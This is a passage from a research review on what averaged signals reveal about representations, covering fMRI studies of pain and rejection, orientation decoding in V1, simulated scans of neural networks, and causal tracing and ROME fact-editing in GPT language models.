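A result at chance also doesn't mean that there is no relation. The 59% figures have confidence intervals from 47% to 72%. In 165 people, *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* found a small but reliable correlation, 0.017 on average, between brain responses to physical pain and a pattern for social rejection. The correlation with a pattern for physical pain was about four times as large, at 0.074.

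Woo and colleagues did find local patterns that transferred between heat and rejection, in regions such as the posterior cingulate and the striatum, but not in those most closely tied to pain. They warn that neural activity can differ even when voxel patterns are similar, and say that different voxel patterns imply different neural activity. The second claim is reasonable if it means only that the population as a whole behaves differently. It does not establish that heat and rejection activate separate cells, as the second row of the first table shows. Each voxel had a volume of about 55 mm³, enough for 2.8 million neurons at a density of 50,000 per cubic millimetre, and they also smoothed the images.

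In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) applied the same approach to feeling pain and seeing it. In the main experiment, 28 people received painful heat at three temperatures, and also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet while imagining that the injuries were their own. A pattern for physical pain, developed in earlier research, distinguished the highest heat from the lowest in every participant, but did not track how painful the pictures seemed. A new pattern trained on the pictures was correct for every participant on the pictures, but its 64% accuracy on heat was not reliably above chance. The correlation between the two patterns across 104,360 voxels was −0.03.

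This result is stronger than one from a single sample because it uses a pattern from earlier data. But heat on the skin and a photograph reach the brain through different senses, and people have to interpret the photograph. Krishnan and colleagues retrained the picture pattern without data from the visual cortex and got much the same result, so simple visual processing does not explain the separation. The pattern drew largely on regions that people use to think about other minds.

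Decoders can also separate experiences that most people would place in the same category. Zhang, Qing and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts*, showed people videos of others being excluded or separated from someone close. A decoder trained to distinguish these two kinds of social pain was correct 97% of the time in a new group of 35 people. So two experiences can have separate patterns and still have a good deal in common. Whether a decoder trained on one experience also works on another is better evidence of what the two share.

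### Evidence for a shared system

Proponents of a shared system have never claimed that physical and social pain are identical. Meyer, Williams and Eisenberger (2015) found in *Why Social Pain Can Live on* that reliving social pain engaged the dACC and anterior insula more than reliving physical pain did, while reliving physical pain engaged sensory regions more. They attribute the overlap mainly to distress.

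Drug studies provide a different kind of evidence because they intervene on the system instead of only observing it. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment in which acetaminophen (paracetamol), a common painkiller, reduced social pain. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which opioid antagonists, which block the receptors for the body's own painkilling chemicals, altered brain responses both to participants' own pain and to other people's.

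Such results support the claim that physical pain and social rejection depend on some of the same chemistry. They do not show where in the brain that chemistry acts, because a drug in the bloodstream reaches the whole brain. Woo and colleagues suggest that painkillers may act on general responses to stress and unpleasant events, which would affect both experiences even if separate cells represented them.

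Rejection can also change how much physical pain hurts. Bungert and colleagues had 20 women with borderline personality disorder and 20 without it play Cyberball before receiving heat, and both groups reported more pain after exclusion. Earlier experiments had mixed results, and some found that rejection dulled pain. Either effect shows that rejection influences pain, which could happen through connections between separate populations of neurons.

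Some decoders do transfer between observed and felt pain. In *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* (2020), Zhou, Li and colleagues showed 238 people pictures of injured limbs and of faces in pain. Patterns trained on these pictures also predicted heat pain in a separate set of scans, but did not respond to upsetting pictures without pain. This conflicts with Krishnan and colleagues' result, possibly because Krishnan and colleagues trained their picture pattern to predict how intense the pain seemed, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish painful pictures from harmless ones.

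People may also differ in how much their responses to the two kinds of pain overlap. As many as a quarter say that they feel pain themselves when they see someone else hurt. Li and colleagues recruited 40 such people and 25 others. In their experiment, a cue announced a shock either to the participant or to the experimenter, who only pretended to receive hers. Ordinary activation maps did not differ between the groups. But in regions involved in physical pain, a decoder was worse at distinguishing the participant's own shocks from the experimenter's in people who feel others' pain. Their responses to the two could be more similar, or their data could be noisier. If the responses are more similar, averaging over participants may have hidden a shared response that only some of them have.

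### Inferring pain from activity in the cingulate

The argument from Cyberball also depends on reverse inference. The dACC is active when people are in pain, and it was active when they were excluded, so exclusion must involve something like pain. Bayes' rule gives the strength of such an inference:

$$P(\text{pain}\mid\text{active})=\frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{pain})\,P(\text{pain})}{P(\text{active}\mid\text{pain})\,P(\text{pain})+P(\text{active}\mid\text{no pain})\,P(\text{no pain})}$$

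Suppose a region is active in 41% of studies of pain and 9% of all other studies. If half of all studies concerned pain, the probability that a study reporting activity in the region concerned pain would be 0.41/(0.41 + 0.09), or 82%. If only 410 of 10,903 studies concerned pain, about 168 of those and about 944 of the others would report activity there, and the probability would fall to 15%. If the region were then active in only 1% of the other studies, the probability would rise to 62%, even though the region would still be active in 41% of pain studies.

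The totals in this example come from Neurosynth, a database that links the brain coordinates in published studies to the words those studies use often. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) used it in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*. Many tasks activate the dACC, but they argued that most researchers had wrongly focused on the probability of activity given a task, when identifying the region's function requires the probability of a mental process given activity. They checked eight points along the dACC against the terms "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience". Seven points gave reliable evidence for pain, one of these also did for conflict, and none did for executive or salience.

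Neurosynth assigns every term a prior probability of 50% so that common terms do not dominate rare ones. Lieberman and Eisenberger warned that a score of 0.82 therefore does not mean an 82% chance that the activity came from a pain study. They relied mainly on Z-scores, which measure the strength of evidence for an association. A region can have a high Z-score for pain and still be active most often for other reasons.

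Yarkoni rejected the conclusion in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, although it rested on a framework he had developed. Lieberman and Eisenberger defended the conclusion, and he replied in *Still not selective* (2015). In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues then estimated the probability without the artificial prior. They took one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had linked to pain, found 647 studies reporting activity within 8 mm of it, and read the titles and abstracts of the first 240. Only 12% of these were about pain, and half were about cognition.

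That 12% partly reflects what researchers choose to study, so it is not the probability that a person with an active dACC is in pain. In an experiment where half the trials are painful, the appropriate prior would be 50%. Neither figure supports the claim that the region is selective for pain, because it is often active without pain. A similar problem applies to Kross and colleagues' comparison of their sensory regions with more than 500 published studies, which found that activity there predicted physical pain with up to 88% accuracy. That percentage depends on the mix of studies in the database, and their own rejection trials activated those regions without painful heat.

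Lieberman and Eisenberger also proposed that the dACC has a broader role in responding to threats to survival, such as hunger, breathlessness and rejection. Wager and colleagues objected that such a role is hard to reconcile with selectivity for pain. They estimate that the dACC contains about 550 million neurons, and cite recordings in which cells there responded to attention, expected reward and movement, and only a small minority were related to pain. Krishnan and colleagues add that parts of the dACC usually associated with pain can be active even in people born unable to feel pain.

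## What survives averaging: visual cortex and simulated scans of artificial networks

Averaging can hide which cells respond, as it may have done for pain and rejection, but some information can survive it. The best evidence comes from the primary visual cortex (V1), where researchers used ordinary fMRI to read out a property that cells represent on a much finer scale than a voxel.

Most V1 cells respond best to edges at one tilt, or orientation, and cells with the same preference sit together in columns. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* gives the width of these columns in humans as 0.7 to 0.8 mm. The preferred orientation changes step by step across the surface of the cortex and completes a full cycle in about 2 mm. A 3 mm voxel therefore contains cells for every orientation, and its average response should be about the same for all of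 them.

### Reading the tilt of a grating

In *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, Kamitani and Tong (2005) showed four people gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) at eight orientations 22.5° apart. They scanned with 3 mm voxels and trained a decoder for each person on 400 voxels from V1 and the neighbouring area V2. On trials left out of the training, the decoder's typical error ranged from 18° to 31° across the four people, compared with 53° for guessing. Most wrong predictions were of a neighbouring orientation. The stripes changed position at random at most four times a second, so the decoder could not rely on which parts of the screen were bright. In two of the people, a decoder trained on one day's scans worked almost as well on scans from 31 or 40 days later.

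No single voxel was much use. Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, used only two gratings, tilted 45° to the left and to the right. With the most selective voxel in V1, their decoder was right about 60% of the time. With 20 to 50 voxels it reached about 80%, from a single two-second measurement. If $k$ voxels each allow accuracy $p$ and their noise is independent, the accuracy of all of them together is

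$$P_k = \Phi\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Eleven voxels at 60% would be enough to reach 80%. Real voxels share some of their noise, and most were less selective than the best one, so it is not surprising that the decoder needed more. When Haynes and Rees averaged activity over V1, as a conventional analysis would, they found no difference between the gratings at all.

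They also flashed gratings between masking patterns that made the tilt invisible. Participants guessed the orientation correctly 50.3% of the time, no better than chance, but a decoder using 100 voxels was right about 57% of the time. So V1 can carry information that the person cannot report.

### Uneven columns or a large-scale map

Kamitani and Tong's explanation was that voxels sample the columns unevenly. Columns vary in width and strength, and blood vessels do not drain them all equally, so each voxel gets slightly more signal from some orientations than others.

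The arithmetic makes this plausible. A 3 mm square of cortex has room for about 16 columns of 0.75 mm. If their preferences were independent, averaging would shrink the difference between two gratings to a quarter of its size in one column, a far smaller loss than in a voxel of unclustered neurons. Real columns follow a regular cycle, which cancels more of the difference than independent preferences would, so how much remains depends heavily on how irregular the cycle is. Kamitani and Tong simulated a row of columns under coarse voxels. Decoding was poor when the cycle was perfectly regular, but resembled the results from real brains when the columns' preferences had small random variations.

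But voxels could also differ because of a pattern much larger than a voxel. V1 contains a map of the visual field, and its voxels may respond slightly more to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze (radial stripes) than to stripes at right angles to these (tangential stripes). A grating tilted to the right is roughly radial in the upper right and lower left of the visual field, and roughly tangential in the other two quarters. For a grating tilted to the left, the pattern is reversed. A decoder could therefore tell the two gratings apart by comparing whole quarters of the map, without information from columns.

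Kamitani and Tong had considered this. They divided their voxels into 16 sections by direction from the centre of gaze and equalised the average response of every section on every trial. The decoder's mean error rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°, so they concluded that local variation supplied most of the information.

Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, disagreed. They slowly rotated a grating while scanning three people with 2 mm voxels, and in separate sessions found the part of the visual field to which each voxel responded. A voxel's preferred orientation correlated with its direction from the centre of gaze at 0.52, as a radial map would predict. They then tested whether decoding depended on this map. Let $y$ be a voxel's response over time to the rotating grating, and $x$ the wave it would produce if it simply preferred radial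 stripes. They removed the second from the first:

$$r = y - \frac{y \cdot x}{x \cdot x}\,x$$

The remaining signal allowed no better decoding than they would expect from errors in measuring the map. In a complementary test, they merged all voxels with similar directions from the centre into a few large ones. This should destroy any information from columns but leave the map intact, and they report that the map was sufficient for decoding.

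### Neighbouring voxels with opposite preferences

Many researchers had tried to settle the matter by filtering out large-scale patterns and checking whether decoding still worked. Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, point out that this method is flawed because some voxels contain mostly cortex and others mostly white matter, so neighbours can respond to the same large-scale preference with different strengths. After filtering, these differences look like fine detail, but they cannot turn a preference for radial stripes into a preference for tangential ones. If neighbouring voxels reliably prefer opposite orientations, a single smooth map is not the whole explanation.

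Alink and colleagues looked for such voxels in 18 people, using 2 mm voxels in small patches of V1. They used one part of the data to sort voxels by preference and train the decoder, then tested the decoder on the rest. As in the split-half test of the face area, a preference produced by noise would not carry over to the test data. They also used pairs of spirals that cross every radius at 45°, in opposite directions. A preference for radial stripes cannot distinguish the two spirals in a pair, although a known preference for vertical stripes could.

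| Voxels the decoder used | Accuracy on gratings | Accuracy on spirals |
|---|---|---|
| All voxels in the patches | 74% | 68% |
| Those with the expected preference (radial for gratings, vertical for spirals) | 75% | 68% |
| Those with the opposite preference (tangential, horizontal) | 63% | 56% |

The voxels with the opposite preference, for the tangential grating, made up 43.9% of voxels and did worse, but still better than chance. So the large-scale preferences are real, and something else varies from voxel to voxel. Alink and colleagues suggest that this variation may come from veins, which are about as wide as the voxels and may happen to drain more blood from columns of one orientation than another. They do not claim to have measured columns.

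The shape of the stimulus may explain part of their result. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, built a model of V1 in which the simulated cells covered all orientations evenly. Each simulated voxel summed the responses of all the cells at its location, so it should have had no orientation preference. But when gratings were shown to the model inside a ring-shaped window, the voxels near the window's edges preferred radial stripes. Where a grating stops at an edge, it contains a mixture of orientations and stripe widths. This mixture, and therefore the total response, depends on the angle between the stripes and the edge.

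Roth and colleagues confirmed this in 13 people by overlaying the same gratings with either rings or wedges. Switching between the two overlays rotated the voxels' preferred orientations by 90°, as the model predicted. A decoder trained with one overlay did worse than chance with the other, but worked again once they shifted its orientation labels by 90°. Alink and colleagues' gratings were crossed by thin grey lines in both directions, and Roth and colleagues argue that such extra edges would produce a mixture of radial and tangential preferences.

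Roth and colleagues found no sign of a signal from columns, even with 0.9 mm voxels, and consider it settled that large-scale effects dominate orientation decoding at ordinary resolutions. They cite an experiment in which moving the scanner's slices by 1 mm between training and testing left accuracy unchanged. Alink and colleagues found that a 1 mm shift reduced accuracy for most voxel sets, but they shifted the images after the scan, which also blurs them. The evidence favours large-scale effects as the main source of the decodable signal. The smaller remainder could come from columns, veins or edges, and no experiment here separates the three.

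This result is mixed for the argument about averaging. Voxels did preserve information about orientation, and some findings stand whatever the source of that information. For instance, when Kamitani and Tong overlaid two gratings and asked people to attend to one, they could decode which one people were attending to. But the decoder's success revealed little about the cells inside a voxel, because in Roth and colleagues' model, a voxel that pools every orientation equally still appears to prefer one.

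### Scanning a network as if it were a brain

Researchers cannot record every cell in a voxel of human cortex to see which account is correct. They can, however, simulate a scan of an artificial network and compare it with the activity of every unit.

In *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016) simulated scans of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They used its first five layers, which are convolutional, meaning that each layer detects the same set of visual features at every position in the image. Each layer's output is a stack of maps, one per feature, in which neighbouring units respond to that feature in neighbouring parts of the image. This arrangement resembles the map of the visual field in V1. In the first layer, each map is 55 by 55 units.

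Each simulated voxel was a weighted average of the units around one position, taken across all the feature maps:

$$v_j = \sum_f w_{jf} \sum_x g_s(x - x_j)\, a_f(x)$$

Here $a_f(x)$ is the activity of the unit for feature $f$ at position $x$, and $x_j$ is the centre of voxel $j$. The bell-shaped function $g_s$ gives more weight to units near the centre, and its width $s$ is the averaging range. The feature weights $w_{jf}$ are random positive numbers that sum to one, because a real voxel is unlikely to sample every kind of cell equally. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen simulated 12 people for each layer, with 500 voxels per person. They added noise and gave each person a different averaging range, between 0 and 16 map positions. They then tried to identify which of the five layers had produced the data, using only the voxels.

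To do so, they compared patterns of distances instead of individual voxels. They calculated how different the voxel patterns were for each pair among 92 photographs, which gave 4,186 distances. The full set, called a representational dissimilarity matrix, shows which images produce similar patterns in a layer. Researchers can calculate it for voxels and for units without matching one to the other.

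Averaging can change these distances drastically. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen illustrate the worst case with short horizontal or vertical bars on the left and right of a small disc. If four groups of cells respond, one to each orientation on each side, then the responses of all four groups differ between a pair of horizontal bars and a pair of vertical bars. Only one group's response differs between a pair of horizontal bars and a single horizontal bar on the left. But if one voxel covers both groups on the left and another covers both groups on the right, the voxels respond identically to the two pairs and still respond differently to the horizontal pair and the single bar, so the order of similarity is reversed.

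With photographs, the distortion was still large enough to mislead.

| Method of identifying the layer | Layers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Find the layer whose distances correlate best with the voxels' distances, ignoring averaging | 1, 2 and 5 |
| Calculate the probability of each layer, ignoring averaging | 1 and 3 |
| Calculate the probability of each layer, allowing for averaging | all five |

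In the second row, the analysis wrongly attributed the data from layers 2, 4 and 5 to layer 3, each time with a probability close to 1. The analysis was based on the false assumption that the distances came from the original units, and under that assumption layer 3 was by far the best match.

The averaging range matters because it moves the distances so far. Two simulated scans of the same layer with different ranges often differed more than scans of two different layers. In a real brain the range is also unknown, since it depends on a person's blood vessels and on how their cortex maps the visual field. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen dealt with this by calculating how well each layer $m$ explained the measured distances $d$ under 20 possible ranges $s_i$, and averaging the results:

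$$p(m \mid d) \propto p(m)\,\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p(d \mid m, s_i)$$

This identified the right layer in 58 of the 60 individual datasets, without using the range or noise level of any dataset. It worked because the distances from one layer never matched those from another, whatever the range used for each.

The test was favourable because the analysis assumed the same kind of averaging that had produced the data, and the true layer was always among the five candidates. A researcher studying a brain can be sure of neither condition. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen say that they had not yet tried the method on real scans and did not know how it would behave when its assumptions failed. The method also identifies only which layer the voxels came from, not what any unit in that layer does.

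### Random pooling and local pooling

Some averages distort much less. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, applies to $P$ points in a space of $N$ dimensions. If each new measurement is a randomly weighted sum of the $N$ coordinates, then with enough measurements the distances between the points stay approximately the same, apart from a change of scale. The number of measurements needed grows only with the logarithm of $P$ and does not depend on $N$. If cells with different preferences were scattered at random through a region, a few hundred voxels could therefore reproduce the similarities among stimuli, however many cells each voxel contained. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen suggest that this may be why scans and cell recordings sometimes give surprisingly similar results.

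Scanner noise limits this benefit, because the undistorted signal from scattered cells may be too faint to measure, as with the identity of a face. Clustered cells give a stronger signal, but it exaggerates whatever varies slowly across the cortex.

### Smoothness as a condition

Researchers have used fMRI to recover sensible similarities, for instance that a robin resembles a sparrow more than a penguin. In *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, Guest and Love (2017) inferred from this success that the brain must represent things in a way that keeps such similarities detectable even with so coarse a method.

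They derived two conditions. Activity has to vary gradually enough across the cortex that different voxels end up with different totals. If it alternates rapidly within every voxel, all the totals come out the same. The other condition, which they call functional smoothness, is that similar stimuli produce similar patterns of activity. For stimuli $x_1$ and $x_2$ that produce patterns $y_1$ and $y_2$,

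$$\text{sim}(x_1, x_2) \propto \text{sim}(y_1, y_2)$$

They measured how nearly this holds by correlating the two similarities over many pairs.

Some efficient codes fail the second condition completely. Suppose a stimulus has three features, each either +1 or −1. A factorial code represents it by eight numbers: a constant 1, the three features, the three products of two features, and the product of all three. If all the features are +1, all eight numbers are +1. Changing one feature to −1 flips four of them, so the correlation-like overlap between the two patterns is zero. The overlap is also zero for every other pair of different stimuli, so similar stimuli are no closer than dissimilar ones. Cryptographic hash functions, which computers use to give files scrambled identifiers, destroy similarity in much the same way. If a brain region used only such a code, fMRI could not show which stimuli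 resembled each other, even with perfect resolution.

Guest and Love then tested artificial networks, starting with randomly weighted ones of up to eight layers, with 100 units per layer. The inputs were a random pattern and 19 increasingly distorted copies of it. Functional smoothness fell from 0.86 after one layer to 0.22 after eight. Each layer slightly exaggerated the differences between inputs, until even small distortions led to unrelated patterns.

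They also examined Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, with 40 photographs from eight categories. In a middle layer, the network's responses to lions were more like its responses to robins than to guitars. In a later layer, its responses to different tigers were still alike, but they were hardly more like its responses to lions than to banjos. The network had learned to give each category its own label, and most of the similarity between categories had gone. If the later stages of human vision work similarly, scans should reveal less about similarity there. This is another reason not to treat a failure to find similarity in a region as evidence that the region plays no part in recognition.

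In these tests Guest and Love compared the activations directly, whereas Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen averaged neighbouring units. The results are therefore evidence about functional smoothness, not about what information averaging units into voxels would lose. They also don't show how much of the change in Inception-v3 came from depth and how much from training it to separate labels. When a reviewer asked for a comparison with a network trained on another task, Guest and Love replied in the published paper that no unsupervised network was yet as accurate.

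The reviewers, whose comments eLife published with Guest and Love's replies, objected mainly to the scope of the claim. Rogier Kievit argued that the success of fMRI shows only that some substantial part of the brain's activity is smooth. Other codes could operate in the same tissue at the same time, and fMRI would miss them. Stefano Panzeri added that the part fMRI misses might matter just as much. Guest and Love accepted this, and the revised paper allows for a mixture of codes, at least some of which must be smooth. They also softened a statement that researchers interested in the brain's computations "should" prefer the level of detail that fMRI captures, changing "should" to "may".

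Researchers can decode orientation even though orientation columns alternate within a voxel, so activity does not have to be smooth inside voxels as long as voxels differ from one another. Guest and Love revised that part of their argument in response to this objection. Functional smoothness is not always necessary either. A decoder trained on earlier trials with the same stimuli could learn to recognise each pattern of a factorial code, and would fail only with new stimuli. The conditions are therefore strictest for claims about similarity and for decoders that have to generalise to new stimuli.

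### Units without neighbours

In the cortex of some species, nearby cells tend to have similar preferences, so position carries information. According to *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus*, primates and cats have orientation columns, but in the V1 of rodents, cells with different preferred orientations are mixed at random, so even a small voxel there would average away most of the difference between the responses to two gratings.

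The units within a layer of a language model are a more extreme case, since their order is arbitrary. Take the MLP of one layer in GPT-2 XL, with its 6,400 neurons, and call its input $h$. If $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the two sets of weights and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, its output, leaving out constant terms, is

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}h) = (W_{\text{out}}P^{\top})\,\phi(P\,W_{\text{in}}h)$$

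for any matrix $P$ that only reorders the neurons. Each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights and merely changes its number. The reordered model gives exactly the same answers to every prompt. A reviewer of Guest and Love made the same point about images: shuffling the units of a representation leaves the representation unchanged, although it no longer looks like a picture.

So it would be meaningless to treat neurons 1 to 100 as a voxel. Two models with identical behaviour could have different averages for those hundred neurons. There is also no reason to expect neuron 57 to resemble neuron 58 more than neuron 4,000. If the neurons' responses to two prompts differ in unrelated ways, with no overall rise or fall, the average over all 6,400 will differ by only about an eightieth as much as a typical neuron does. A computer can measure that small difference exactly, but averaging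 still replaces 6,400 numbers with one.

AlexNet was different because its architecture fixes each unit's position in the image, so Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen could average over positions. The order of its feature maps is as arbitrary as the order of neurons in a language model, and they used random weights to average across the maps. Language models do have some fixed structure, since both tokens and layers come in order. The ten adjacent layers that Meng and colleagues restored together therefore form a meaningful sequence. Attention heads also group units in a way that isn't arbitrary. The heads in a layer can be renumbered, but moving a single unit from one head to another would generally change the model's output, because each head applies its own attention weights.

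Activation patching does not require smoothness, because restoring every unit in a layer has the same effect however the units are numbered. In cortex, a strong voxel response in a region known to have columns or clusters is a reason to suspect that many of the voxel's cells have similar preferences. A high score for a layer, however, does not support the same inference about its neurons, because their numbering does not indicate where to look.

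## Facts attributed to the middle layers of GPT models

Perhaps the best-known high score for a group of layers comes from a 2022 study of factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, their three-run version of activation patching, and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in the MLPs of its middle layers while it processes the last token of the subject's name. They then changed facts in the model by editing a single layer. Later tests showed that the tracing and editing evidence were largely unrelated, although they had seemed to support each other.

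### Tracing one fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" through GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle". The researchers then restored the clean MLP outputs at one token in one group of layers, and repeated this for every token and every group to map the prompt.

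Meng and colleagues scored each place by the rise in probability. Hase and colleagues divided that rise by the amount the noise had removed:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.6, for example, the effect would be 0.599/0.922, or 0.65. That would show that the restored values are enough to recover most of the lost probability, but not that the model normally depends on them.

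### Averaging over layers and over facts

The published maps for GPT-2 XL are averages across 1,000 facts that the model completes correctly. The correct answer had a mean probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted runs, leaving a gap of about 18.6 percentage points to recover.

| What Meng and colleagues restored at the subject's last token | Highest average gain |
|---|---|
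| The whole hidden state after one layer (layer 15) | 8.7 points |
| The MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers (centred on layer 17) | 6.6 points |
| The attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | 1.6 points |

The first row involves only layer 15, but its result also reflects earlier layers. A hidden state is a running total of what earlier layers have added, so a high score at layer 15 means that the necessary information had accumulated by that point. The other two rows separate the MLPs from attention, but only for ten layers at a time.

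Sliding a ten-layer window along the model has much the same effect as smoothing a brain scan. Neighbouring points on the map share nine of their ten layers, so the map has to look smooth. If only layer 17 mattered, the map would still show a raised band ten layers wide. The ends of the model cause another distortion, which Hase and colleagues describe for GPT-J. A window centred on layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, while one centred on layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage over layers 1 to 4. When Hase and colleagues used narrower windows, many peaks moved towards the first and last layers.

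Averaging over facts also hides variation between them. When Meng and colleagues chose the best window separately for each fact, anywhere in the prompt, the answer's probability rose to 23.6% on average. That recovers 82% of the gap, compared with 35% for the best fixed place on the averaged map. The two figures differ because the best place varies from fact to fact, much as a brain area varies in position from person to person.

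Some individual facts do not fit the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the word "Madame". In another case, no window inside a person's name was decisive, and the model seems to have guessed from the word "performing" in the prompt that the person played the piano. In cases like the last two, the model may be guessing from a cue instead of recalling a fact about the subject.

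Another experiment by Meng and colleagues gives stronger evidence for the MLPs' role. They restored one hidden state at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring a later state still did. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such change. So when the restored state is in an early layer, recovering the answer depends on MLPs in later layers. This conclusion doesn't depend on the height of a peak, although it still concerns many MLPs together.

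Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add the subject's properties to the running total, and that attention in later layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test this, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key $k$ is the activity of the layer's MLP neurons at the subject's last token, and the value $v = Wk$ is the MLP's output at that token.

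Suppose the experimenters want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. They first compute a key $k_*$ for "Space Needle", averaged over several texts that end with that name. Then they search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. Finally, they change the matrix so that this key returns this value:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

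Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as required. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how keys usually vary together, and including it reduces the change along directions in which other keys are often large.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the true one for essentially all the original prompts and for 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the new answers but reduced the 78.1% to 40.4%.

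They then repeated the edits at different layers. Edits around layer 18 carried over best to reworded prompts. That layer is close to the peak of the tracing map, and they took the match as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts. But the edits worked in only one direction. Changing the location the model gives for the Space Needle does not change the landmark it gives for Seattle, and changing both takes two edits.

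### Ten layers together and one at a time

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much of the peak came from restoring layers together. They restored each MLP in GPT-2 XL on its own and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. If each layer contributed separately, these sums would equal the effects of restoring the same layers as a window.

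Instead, the window's peak was 1.40 times the peak of the sums for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15, so using a window greatly strengthened what had been a slight concentration of the effect in the middle layers.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers can give a different result from restoring a single layer. When only one layer is restored, its neighbours still add outputs computed from the noised subject, whereas restoring the whole window blocks this corrupted information. The layers may also perform a computation together that none can perform alone. In either case, they advise treating the result as a joint effect of the full window, and trying single layers first.

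The probability scale could account for part of the excess. Suppose ten layers contribute equally and independently to the log-odds of the answer, and together raise its probability from 8.5% to 15.1%, which is about the average gain that Meng and colleagues reported. Each layer alone would add 0.52 percentage points. The ten separate effects would sum to 5.2 points, against 6.6 for the window, a ratio of 1.27 without any interaction between the layers. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% with both of their scoring methods, one of which does not use probabilities.

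The choice of corruption mattered even more. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts and, instead of adding noise, replaced one subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. This made the clear peak around layer 16 barely visible. Across window sizes, the peaks were two to five times higher with noise than with replaced subjects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings by giving it inputs unlike those in its training. Their evidence comes from another task, in which a smaller model, GPT-2 small, has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The heads that copy the answer normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave 0.26 to that name and 0.21 to the other. But Zhang and Nanda do not call the results from noise illusory, and on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement produced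 sharper peaks than noise did.

The two corruptions also remove different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so restoring activations after a replacement can reveal only where the model processes what distinguishes them. Noise also removes the information that the subject is a landmark. An fMRI researcher makes the same choice when deciding whether to compare faces with houses or with a blank screen.

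Even the claim about the subject's last token depends on how the experimenter measures recovery. Zhang and Nanda used the probability of the correct answer and, as an alternative, the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the wrong one. They summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the same sum for the subject's middle tokens.

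| Corruption | Ratio, scored by probability | Ratio, scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The middle tokens had the larger total with noise and the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for most purposes, partly because a probability already near zero cannot fall much further, which hides components that work against the correct answer.

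### Whether tracing predicts where an edit will work

If tracing finds the layers that store a fact, those should be the best layers to edit. Meng and colleagues had compared the two only after averaging over facts. Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact, for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME to insert a false answer $o$ at each of nine layers and measured success as

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o) - p_{\text{before}}(o)}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o)}$$

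They compared this score with the tracing effect of a five-layer window centred on the edited layer. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

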